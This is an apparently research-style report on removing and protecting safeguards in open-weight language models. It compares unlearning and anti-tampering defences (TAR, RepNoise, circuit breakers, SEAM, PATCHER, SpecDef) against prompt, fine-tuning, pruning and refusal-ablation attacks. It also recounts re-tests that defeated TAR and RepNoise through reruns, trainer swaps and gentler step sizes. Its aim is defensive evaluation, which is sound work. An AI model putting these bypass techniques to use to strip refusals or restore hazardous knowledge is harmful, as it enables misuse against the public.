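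The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two disturbed its activations at the input or in a middle layer. One pruned the model by setting its least important weights to zero. Another fine-tuned it on harmless text unrelated to biology. The last two fine-tuned it to bring back the suppressed knowledge, one through low-rank adapters and one by adjusting all the weights.

Each attack had to use the same added text or the same edit for every question. An attack therefore couldn't succeed by supplying the answer to a particular question, so a higher score meant the model had regained access to knowledge.

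For each method, the researchers reported the version with the best unlearning score. The score is the drop in accuracy on WMDP-Bio minus the drop in general ability, divided by the largest useful drop in accuracy, from the original level to that of guessing. It ranges from 0 for the original model to 1 for a perfect method. Representation rerouting lowered accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, so its score was (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96.

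| Method | What the training does | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | Raises error on hazardous text while keeping it low elsewhere | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | Disrupts activations on hazardous text | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
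| RMU + LAT | Does the same while an attack disturbs the activations | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | Pushes activations on hazardous text towards random noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | Imitates a model that doesn't know the subject | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | Turns activations on hazardous text at right angles to their old direction | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
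| TAR | Practises against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Removes patterns in the activations that the subject depends on | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

The best prompt attack raised the unlearned models' scores by 1 to 14 percentage points, and the best tampering attack raised them by 8 to 47. Representation rerouting had removed 44 points of accuracy, of which prompting recovered 2 and tampering recovered 40. The ELM model had the lowest score before any attack, but after tampering it scored slightly above the original model's 0.70.

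TAR resisted tampering best, but the model trained with it lost much of its fluency, as did the one trained with gradient difference. Their low unlearning scores reflect this damage.

The table gives no evidence that the methods that best resist prompt attacks are also among the best against tampering. Representation rerouting ranks second of eight after prompt attacks but sixth after tampering, while RMU ranks sixth after prompt attacks and second after tampering. By this report's own calculation from the eight rows, the rank correlation is about −0.15, on a scale where 1 means the two orders are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Without the two models that had lost their fluency, it is about −0.2.

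With only eight data points, a correlation would have to reach about 0.74 in either direction to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a moderate relationship could exist undetected. The scores after prompt attacks also lie within 12 points of each other, so small measurement errors could change their order. The table therefore can't prove that the two kinds of resistance are unrelated, but it does show that a model can do well against prompt attacks and very poorly against tampering.

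The tampering attacks also took little computation. Each of the two token searches guided by the weights ran the model at least 2,560 times, and one of them ran it up to 25,600 times. None of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 50 weight updates, and in one of them, a single update raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. Such a small change suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights, although the prompts had not elicited it.

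Adding more prompt attacks of the same kinds would probably not have helped much. Across the 65 versions, the prompt attacks' success rates had pairwise correlations of 0.78 to 0.97, so the attacks tended to succeed and fail on the same models. The tampering attacks differed more, both from each other and from the prompt attacks.

### Why tampering tests predict more about prompts than the reverse

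On 64 of the 65 versions, the stronger of the two targeted fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The researchers then tried a prompt attack that AISI had developed and kept secret from the people who trained the defences. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 versions.

The inequality alone does not guarantee this, because it applies to true worst cases and both figures come from incomplete searches. A good prompt search can beat a poor choice of edit, as happened with the original Llama model, where prompting reached 0.75 and tampering 0.71.

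A likely explanation is that prompt attacks need more than fine-tuning attacks do. A prompt attack works only if the knowledge is still in the weights and some text can bring it out. Targeted fine-tuning mainly needs the knowledge to be there, because it can restore the model's ability to use it. If a serious attempt at fine-tuning fails, the knowledge is probably missing, and prompts will probably fail too. A failed prompt attack is weaker evidence, because the knowledge may still be there and the testers may not have tried a prompt that brings it out.

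A high score after fine-tuning is a cautious estimate of how bad an undiscovered prompt could be. It does not mean that a prompt attack will succeed, as most rows of the table show. Che and colleagues found milder forms of tampering more useful for predicting which models prompt attacks will succeed on. Disturbing the activations at the input or in a middle layer, pruning, and fine-tuning on unrelated text all tended to work best on the models that were most vulnerable to prompts. Of these, only pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text clearly correlated with the success of AISI's secret attack.

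The researchers also tried to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under a few other attacks. When they used four attacks as predictors, including tampering among the four improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of how well prompt attacks work on average, which other prompt attacks predicted better. A company that hosts a closed model therefore has some reason to run tampering tests on it, mainly if the company is worried about rare, severe failures.

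All 65 versions descend from one model with 8 billion weights, and versions from the same training run resemble one another, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. Tampering results from WMDP-Bio were also only weakly informative about prompt attacks measured with AISI's own biology questions, except for pruning and the unrelated fine-tuning.

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine versions of the same Llama model, using requests for harmful help instead of biology questions. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on the eight versions trained to refuse such requests, but not on the ninth, which was trained to comply with everything. The researchers saw no clear correlation between the models' results under tampering and their results under prompt attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out.

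The same experiment included Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. Fine-tuning results correlated with Cascade's but did not generally exceed them. A short fine-tuning test can therefore underestimate what a skilled attacker could achieve with text alone. Testers who want a cautious estimate still need strong prompt attacks as well as fine-tuning.

### Evidence from other models

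Later work extends the comparison beyond a single Llama model, mostly by measuring refusals instead of suppressed knowledge. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, and all of them scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after the most effective tampering. Tampering nearly eliminated large differences between the models. Before tampering, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 and its base version, which lacks the same further training, scored 0.31. Afterwards, all the models of about that size without special defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

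Che and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 3 8B hardened with representation rerouting and with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations while teaching it to refuse. They describe both methods as state of the art for resisting jailbreaks. Under malicious tampering, the hardened models refused roughly 9% to 13% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model, so the hardening gave no visible advantage against tampering.

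The weakness also doesn't seem to be confined to small models. In preliminary tests with one form of harmful fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 and the 8B version 0.83, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B 0.81. Some of the lower scores among small models reflected vague or unconvincing answers rather than more frequent refusals.

Kuo and colleagues' tests of refusal ablation show an even clearer reversal. They compared TAR with SEAM, a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. On HarmBench, plain harmful requests succeeded 1% of the time against the SEAM model and 29% of the time against the TAR model, so SEAM would do much better than TAR in a prompt test. After ablation, the rates were 93% for SEAM and 33% for TAR. The order also reversed on their two other sets of requests, although the differences before ablation were only 3 and 4 percentage points.

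The size of the HarmBench reversal is uncertain. In a separate analysis of how many edited versions an attacker needs to try, the same paper reports a rate of 77% for TAR after the full search. SEAM still does worse, but by 16 points instead of 60. A single edit would achieve less in both cases.

Murphy and colleagues found a link in the opposite direction. Jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts also tended to produce stronger attacks when a model was fine-tuned to respond to them. Prompt testing could therefore help evaluators choose which tampering attacks to run, and it takes much less compute than fine-tuning a model for every candidate. But the correlation is across jailbreaks, not across models, so it doesn't suggest that a model that resists prompts will resist tampering. It also rests on few data points, since most of the jailbreaks had little effect as prompts alone.

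Despite this evidence, Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models do not include tampering tests. The only pre-release tampering tests they knew of were for OpenAI's gpt-oss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes testing models under malicious fine-tuning as necessary for judging the worst case but uncommon.

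Tampering tests also cannot cover every possible attack. Attackers can combine fine-tuning with pruning, merge models or compress them, and each method has many possible settings. Casper and colleagues consider an exhaustive test too expensive to run, and researchers do not yet know which attacks are essential and which are redundant. The worst tampering result that testers find is therefore also a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, but it is the relevant limit for a model with public weights, because attackers can edit those weights.

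## How models are trained to resist tampering

Developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, so they have to address tampering before release, by choosing which weights to publish. Two sets of weights can produce nearly identical answers and still respond very differently to further training. Researchers therefore look for weights that make harmful fine-tuning fail, take much longer, or ruin the model.

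Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) list four conditions for a defence against tampering in *Representation Noising*. It should maximise the number of training steps a successful attack needs, and it should leave the model's ordinary performance roughly unchanged. It should also work against harmful examples the developer never used, and leave the model trainable for harmless tasks. They call a defence viable if an attack takes more steps than the attacker has the resources to run, so the same defence might stop a hobbyist but not a government.

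### TAR: practising against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In the revised version (2025), they assume an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them for about 500 steps. Their threat model excludes jailbreaks and anyone who could pay a large share of the model's original training cost, since that person could train a model without safeguards.

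The developer starts by adding an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. TAR then repeats three steps:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on harmful text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much harmful ability the copy has at several points during this attack.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while penalising any loss of ordinary ability.

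In symbols, the developer looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

*a* · E[*H*(attack(*θ*))] + *b* · *R*(*θ*)

Here attack(*θ*) is the weights after a simulated attack, *H* measures the harm still possible with those weights, and E is the average over different attacks. *R* grows when the model gets worse at harmless text or when its activations on that text drift from their original values. The numbers *a* and *b* set the balance between the two goals. Ordinary refusal training would measure harm at *θ*, the weights before any attack.

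For hazardous knowledge, TAR uses an *H* that rewards uncertainty, which is greatest when the attacked model gives every possible token the same probability. This kept the attacker's prediction error high throughout the simulated attacks. In one longer test of 1,000 steps, the error never fell below 7, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of at most *e*⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1,100. When *H* instead rewarded high prediction error directly, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again.

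The table shows percentage scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Hazardous knowledge is accuracy on WMDP, where guessing yields 25%. The scores after attack are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. General knowledge is accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions before any attack.

| Subject | Hazardous knowledge, undefended | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, after attack | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge with TAR |
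|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The best competing method left biosecurity accuracy at 61.3% after the same attacks, compared with an average of 35.2% for TAR. But TAR's results varied widely. Accuracy was 30% or lower after 18 of the 26 attacks, but above 50% after six, and the strongest attack raised it to 68%, almost the level of the undefended model. An attacker who tries several methods will keep the best result, so 68% is a better guide to the risk than the average.

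How well a model resists tampering also depends on which attacks its training included. Adding one kind of two-stage attack to the training reduced the accuracy recovered by such attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%. A developer can fix a weakness this way only if it finds the weakness before release.

TAR did less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the original model. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, from 8.1 to 6.3.

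The 2024 version of the paper made the stronger claim that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps". Tamirisa and colleagues had tested 28 attacks, some of them 5,000 steps long. Qi, Wei and colleagues then found that results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a software bug that had limited the test attacks to orders already used in the model's training. After they fixed it, resistance still held consistently for 500 steps but varied after that, and the published version claims only "hundreds of steps".

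The training takes a lot of computation, because each of the 750 updates to the biosecurity model needed its own 64-step attack, or 48,000 simulated steps in all. The researchers used eight data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each for a model of only 8 billion weights, and they describe the computation needed to scale up as an open problem. The biosecurity model could still be fine-tuned for harmless purposes. Training on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous knowledge score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, users would have to keep hazardous text out of their data, since training on it can damage the model's general abilities.

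### RepNoise: turning harmful activations into noise

RepNoise, the method that Rosati, Wehner and colleagues propose, doesn't simulate attacks. It tries to remove the material that an attack would build on. The threat model is an attacker who has the weights and fine-tunes them on harmful questions and answers, while the developer can no longer intervene. The training minimises

*S* + *αN* − *βA*

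*S* is the model's error on harmless text, and *A* is its error on harmful text. The formula subtracts *A*, so training pushes that error up. *N* measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, and *α* and *β* are weightings.

Raising the error on harmful text mainly changes the last layers, so it is not enough. The earlier layers still represent the harmful text in an orderly way, and an attacker needs little training to use that representation again. If a layer's activations are noise, later layers cannot restore the information those activations lack. In an experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers kept the first ten layers fixed during the defence training, and attacks raised the model's harmfulness score to about 0.73, as high as for the undefended model. When they trained all the layers, the score after attacks stayed between 0.08 and 0.12.

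The score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from an automatic classifier. In the main test, on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, six attacks of varying strength raised it from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74 without a defence, but only to between 0.08 and 0.13 with RepNoise. Additional refusal training gave no protection, with scores of 0.74 to 0.76. RepNoise lowered performance by at most two percentage points on any of seven standard benchmarks, and the model learned five harmless tasks about as well as before. The main extra requirement the researchers mention is a dataset of matched safe and unsafe answers.

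They also report that attacks with more data and a thorough search for good settings defeated the defence, and that attacks could also defeat it by using harmful questions from a different collection than the one used for the defence. This second weakness is serious because attackers choose their own examples, and a developer can't expect to have similar ones.

### Circuit breakers: redirecting harmful activations

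Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed their method, also known as representation rerouting, to interrupt a harmful answer even when a jailbreak has already got past the model's refusals. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy through low-rank adapters. On harmful text, the training minimises

max(0, cos(*h*′, *h*))

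where *h* is the original model's activations and *h*′ the new model's. The penalty disappears once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, where the cosine is 0. On harmless text, a second penalty keeps *h*′ close to *h*. The training begins with all the weight on redirecting harmful activations and ends with an equal split between the two goals.

The threat model covers attackers who write prompts or directly disturb the model's activations, but not attackers who change its weights. Across nine attacks and a test with plain requests, the average attack success rate against Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's MT-Bench score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00, and the defended model needs no extra computation to run. Even within this threat model, the result may be too optimistic, since Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*,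 reached a 100% success rate with a modified version of one of the attacks.

Research on tampering often uses circuit breakers as a comparison, although their training does not account for later weight changes. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model protected with circuit breakers, the average attack success rate was 84.8%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

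Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, accept that an attacker can train the model and try to make the result useless. Their method, SEAM, relies on the gradient, the list of slopes that tells a training algorithm which way to move each weight. Let *g* be the gradient of the error on harmful examples and *b* the gradient of the error on ordinary ones. An attacker's training step of size *η* changes the weights by −*ηg*. For a small step, the error on ordinary text then changes by about

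−*η*(*g*·*b*)

If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, *g*·*b* is negative and the error on ordinary text goes up. For example, with *g* = (1, 0), *b* = (−0.8, 0.6) and *η* = 0.1, the change in error is −0.1 × (−0.8) = +0.08. The attacker's update makes the model better at producing harmful answers but reduces its general ability.

SEAM therefore adds the cosine between the two gradients to the quantity that training minimises. Another term raises the model's error on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model in the process. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also protected its general abilities. Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights. The researchers estimate these by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change.

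Under this threat model, the attacker has the weights and can choose any fine-tuning method, step size and number of examples. In one test on Llama 2 7B, the researchers used seven categories of harmful content for the defence and seven different ones for the attack. The table shows the harmfulness score and the average score on four general benchmarks, both in per cent.

| Attack | Harmfulness, undefended | General ability, undefended | Harmfulness with SEAM | General ability with SEAM |
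|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Second | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| Third | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. They report that no attack achieved this in their main experiments, and they describe the attacker's position as a no-win situation. By the same rule, however, the weakest attack in the table narrowly succeeded, with 11.7% harmfulness and 49.7% general ability.

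SEAM reduces a model's general ability by less than one percentage point before an attack. Training with its gradient term took about three times as long as training without it. The other defences in the comparison took between roughly half and 1.2 times as long as SEAM.

The calculation with *g* and *b* holds for small steps from the released weights, and an attacker may find a way around the trap. Wang and colleagues tried some such attacks, including one that also trained on ordinary text, and SEAM resisted them. They leave open whether it would withstand attacks designed to preserve the model's abilities, and they did not test very large models. Refusal ablation involves no training steps, so it never sets off the trap. This is probably why it worked so well when Kuo and colleagues used it on SEAM models.

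### Scaling up the simulated attacks

TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps, but a real attacker can train for much longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which makes longer simulations affordable by reusing them. The method runs a long attack on a copy of the model and records the total change in the weights, *δ*. It then makes a series of updates to the original weights *θ*, each of which reduces

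*αL*(*θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *α*)*L*(*θ*)

where *L* is the error on safe answers and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. The model thus learns to answer safely both as released and with the attacker's changes added. If each *δ* served for 50 updates, 750 updates would need 15 simulated attacks instead of the 750 that TAR runs.

The paper includes a theoretical argument for long simulations. During training, the developer can only estimate which weight changes would best protect the model after a real attack. If the real attack lasts *T* steps and the simulated one *S* steps, with *S* no larger than *T*, the relative error of this estimate is at most about

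*η*[*AT* + *B*(*T* − *S*)]

where *A* and *B* depend on how sharply the gradients change. Longer simulations shrink the second part, and reusing *δ* adds only a much smaller term. The first part remains even when *S* equals *T*, and it grows with the length of the attack. The guarantee therefore gets weaker against more patient attackers, however well the developer matches them. The argument also assumes small steps and a developer who trains on the attacker's own data.

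PATCHER is meant to resist an attacker who fine-tunes all the weights. In the headline result, on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, it cut attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% compared with the next best method. On the first set, the rate was 56.0% with the next best method and 18.2% with PATCHER. All three results come from attacks that used one collection of harmful examples. With another collection, PATCHER reduced the rate on the first set of requests only from 76.1% to 71.4%. In both cases the next best method was plain safety training, which did better than TAR and two other specialised defences. According to the paper, the model remained about as useful for ordinary fine-tuning.

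### Locking the weights

Another line of work tries to prevent training altogether. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, make training so slow and unstable that teaching the model any new task becomes impractical. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, develop this idea into a method called SpecDef and prove its limits.

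The method exploits curvature, the rate at which the slope of the error changes as the weights move. Suppose the error is ½*Lw*² for a single weight *w*, where *L* is the curvature. Its slope is *Lw*, so a training step with step size *η* turns *w* into (1 − *ηL*)*w*. With *L* = 1 and *η* = 0.1, each step moves *w* a tenth of the way towards the best value, zero. With *L* = 1,000, the same step size turns *w* into −99*w*, so each step moves the weight further from zero. The attacker has to choose a much smaller step size, and then the rest of the model barely learns. Even for the fastest standard gradient method, the number of steps in the theoretical guarantee grows with the square root of *L*, so raising the curvature 10,000-fold multiplies the number of steps by 100.

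SpecDef raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. For example, a developer could replace a layer that multiplies its input by 2 with two layers, one that multiplies by 20,000 and another that multiplies by 0.0001. The two layers together still multiply by 2, but if training raises the second number by just 0.0001, the output doubles. Similarly, SpecDef amplifies the strongest patterns in a few of the model's tables of weights and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output.

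Applying the defence to ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights takes less than 15 seconds, and it changed benchmark scores by no more than one percentage point. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had undergone unlearning, a multiplier of 10,000 was enough that every attempt to restore biology knowledge broke the model, usually within about ten steps. For refusals, the multiplier had to reach 1 million before every attempt to remove them failed. In the same study, ten earlier defences all failed against ordinary fine-tuning.

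SpecDef also blocks harmless training, so it fails the fourth condition for a good defence. Blocking harmless training removes one of the main reasons for publishing weights, although some developers may accept that. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, for instance, work on locks for cases where worries about unauthorised changes outweigh the benefits of letting people adapt a model (*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*).

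### A limit on slowing training down

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef is not secure, because an attacker who spots the paired layers can multiply them back together. They did not try to hide the pairs, because they could prove that a more general attack would work even if the pairs were hidden.

The paper shows that, under standard assumptions about a network's other components, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the tables of weights. It also shows that an attacker can spread any such change over more layers. If the largest multiplier in an *n*-layer model is *M*, adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers reduces it to *M*^(1/*k*). For example, when *k* = 3, a largest multiplier of 1,000,000 falls to 100.

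This gives the attacker a lasting advantage. If training works as long as no multiplier exceeds 100, a multiplier of 10⁶ requires *k* = 3 and a multiplier of 10¹² requires *k* = 6. Making the multiplier a million times larger therefore only doubles the size of the attacker's model.

In an experiment on a model with 360 million weights, the researchers altered every layer and then attacked their own defence. With a multiplier of 100,000, the attack succeeded once the locked model was about four times its original size. With a multiplier of 10 million, the model had to be about ten times its original size, which raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases are small obstacles at this scale, but for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, a tenfold increase in size would put the attack out of reach of most individuals,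 though not of a government.

The result covers only defences that work by slowing training down through curvature, so it doesn't prove that tamper resistance is impossible. It doesn't cover a model that never learned the dangerous material, for example. The researchers suggest looking at other kinds of protection, such as hardware that runs only approved models, or encryption that lets people use the weights without being able to read them.

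Dionicio, Elahi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* that even if a model fully resisted tampering, an attacker could use its outputs to train a new model and then modify that one. Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, works best when the new model can learn from the probabilities of many possible tokens, not just the most likely one. Their defence scrambles the ranking of those tokens and tries to keep the original model useful.

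### When raising the attacker's cost is worthwhile

A safeguard that a determined attacker can remove may still prevent accidental tampering. Users who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose aren't trying to get around the defence, so the theorem about informed attackers hardly matters. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues consider this the best use for methods like theirs, although a practical version would have to block harmful training without blocking harmless training.

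Deliberate attackers differ in skill and money, and many will give up if a published tool fails. US tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a company that publishes an easily modified model may fall short of that standard. They say their own method raises the initial cost for attackers but "can eventually be circumvented".

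Arditi and colleagues estimated that refusal ablation costs under $5. A defence that made it 100 times as expensive would raise the cost to under $500, which would discourage casual users but few people with a serious plan. Any defence can add at most roughly the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, because beyond that point an attacker has no reason to start from the protected model.

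Sharing modified models further weakens the case for making tampering expensive. If one person spends $5,000 on removing a safeguard and 1,000 people download the result, the cost comes to $5 each. Higher costs therefore help most when few people are both able and inclined to publish a model with its safeguards removed, when platforms take such models down, or when the attacker needs a specialised version that nobody else has made. They can also give defenders more time.

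Developers also have to consider how much a defence degrades the model for ordinary users. TAR's average loss of 10.6 percentage points in general knowledge affects every user and would make a competitor's undefended model look better. Models defended with RepNoise or SEAM lose two points or less on the benchmarks in their own papers, so a developer could justify adding either defence even for a modest gain in resistance, provided the gain is real.

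## Re-tests that broke tamper-resistant models

These defences have mostly shown smaller gains in other researchers' tests than their developers reported. In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested TAR and RepNoise and broke both. They chose these two methods because the developers had clearly stated which attacks each should withstand, and their own attacks stayed mostly within those limits. They attacked the developers' published weights and checked with both teams that their code implemented the methods faithfully.

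### Five runs instead of one

Fine-tuning usually goes through the training examples in a random order, and a different order leads to slightly different weights. The code for the original RepNoise tests kept the order fixed, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. With two of the three step sizes they tried, the most successful of the five attacks made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama 2.

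TAR had the same problem. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original fine-tuning attacks on the TAR model meant to resist biosecurity misuse. According to the original paper, two of these attacks failed completely, and the third raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five different seeds, each attack's best result was above 60%, compared with about 70% for the undefended model.

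Attackers can run an attack several times, test each resulting model and keep the best one. If each run has a one-in-five chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 67% after five runs (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89% after ten. A defence that stops most attempts therefore offers little protection against someone who has the resources to repeat the attack.

### Trainers, settings and prompt formats

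The choice of trainer, the program that carries out fine-tuning, also affected the results. The TAR and RepNoise teams had each written their own. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, the attacks on TAR became more consistent, and RepNoise became as vulnerable as the undefended model. The original RepNoise trainer measured the model's error on the questions and filler tokens as well as the answers, so part of each update went toward predicting text that didn't matter to the attack.

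Qi and colleagues also found that 75% of the questions in the RepNoise test set appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. The original scores are therefore weak evidence of how the defence handles unfamiliar questions.

A small change in the training settings also made one of the original attacks on TAR more reliable. The attack had worked only some of the time, but it worked consistently after Qi and colleagues changed how the size of the updates varied during training. TAR's developers had seen a similar sensitivity, reporting in their 2024 preprint that TAR did not withstand fine-tuning with low-rank adapters.

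The preprint's main result hid this weakness because it averaged 28 attacks, only two of which used adapters. Two attacks that raised accuracy from 25% to 70% would add only about 3 percentage points to that average. Another 18 attacks were variations in the settings for full fine-tuning on a single dataset, so the set was much less varied than its size suggests.

The first TAR model even failed a test that didn't change its weights. It scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio questions when they had no conversational formatting and testers took the most likely letter as its answer. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format. The model tended to reply in sentences, so they had GPT-4o and human readers identify the option it had chosen. Its accuracy was now above 45%, which means much of the knowledge was still available to anyone who typed a question in the ordinary way.

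Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to contaminated data. The examples meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities included a lot of the biology they wanted it to lose. They trained a second model on cleaned data, and Qi and colleagues confirmed that the conversation format no longer raised its score. But this was the model whose accuracy rose above 60% in the repeated attacks.

### How TAR disrupted the start of training

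To find out why such small changes mattered, Qi and colleagues plotted the model's error during the attacks. In the attacks that TAR tended to resist, extremely large gradients made the error shoot up in the first few steps. These steps probably moved the weights much too far and damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When the attack began with smaller steps, this spike largely disappeared and the error fell smoothly towards zero.

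TAR therefore seems to have worked partly by making the start of training unstable. Attackers can get around this fairly easily, because engineers have standard ways to prevent instability, a common problem in ordinary training. Qi and colleagues present this explanation as likely but not proven. It fits a result from TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, who report that when hazardous knowledge stayed low after an attack, general knowledge was low too. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. This pattern also suggests that many of the failed attacks failed because they broke the model.

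Another experiment tested whether the hazardous knowledge had been removed. If it had, training on text without it could not bring it back. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on biology text that TAR's developers had classified as harmless, and accuracy on WMDP-Bio largely recovered. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. One such attack used about half the computation of the largest attack in the original RepNoise tests. Both methods had apparently made the harmful material harder to reach without deleting it.

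### Side effects that MMLU missed

TAR's developers measured the biosecurity model's general knowledge with MMLU, and its score fell by between 12 and 13 percentage points. Qi and colleagues used a wider range of tests and found much larger losses. The table gives their results as percentages. Higher is better for the first six tests, and lower is better for the last two.

| Test | What it measures | Original Llama 3 8B | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
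|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA | True and informative answers | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| HEx-PHI | Harmful requests fulfilled | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
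| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests fulfilled | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

For MMLU, the testers only checked which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, but GSM8K required written solutions, and the TAR models often wrote nonsense. A model can evidently lose most of its ability to write coherent answers and still do fairly well on a multiple-choice test. Qi and colleagues also gave TAR an advantage by trying two prompt formats and reporting the better score.

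The damage extended to answers about harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, and often got garbled replies. They measured fluency with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to another language model, here GPT-2. The original model's answers had a perplexity of 3.8, as if GPT-2 were choosing each token from about four equally likely options. The figure was 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one. Correcting the data fixed the weakness to conversational prompts and improved the reasoning and programming scores, but it made the answers about ordinary biology much worse.

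The last two rows of the table are more worrying for safety, because TAR was meant to restrict hazardous biology but made the model more willing to fulfil other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR's training may have overwritten some of the original refusal training. The separate version of TAR designed to protect refusals also fulfilled more harmful requests than the original model before any tampering (31.4% compared with 14.7% in Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests). Tamirisa and colleagues say they gave priority to the rate after tampering.

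Some of these losses might be avoidable. When Tamirisa and colleagues gave less weight to tamper resistance during training, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on general knowledge instead of 54.7%. But its average accuracy on hazardous biology after attacks was also higher, at 39.9% instead of 35.2%. They did not report whether this version could still do school mathematics.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

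Tamirisa and colleagues posted their paper in August 2024 and revised it in February 2025, after the re-test. In the revision, which also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, they make a much narrower claim.

| | 2024 preprint | 2025 conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed resistance | Thousands of steps | Hundreds of steps |
| Attacker in the threat model | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | About 500 steps |
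| Usual length of a test attack | 1,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Number of biosecurity attacks | 28 | 26 |
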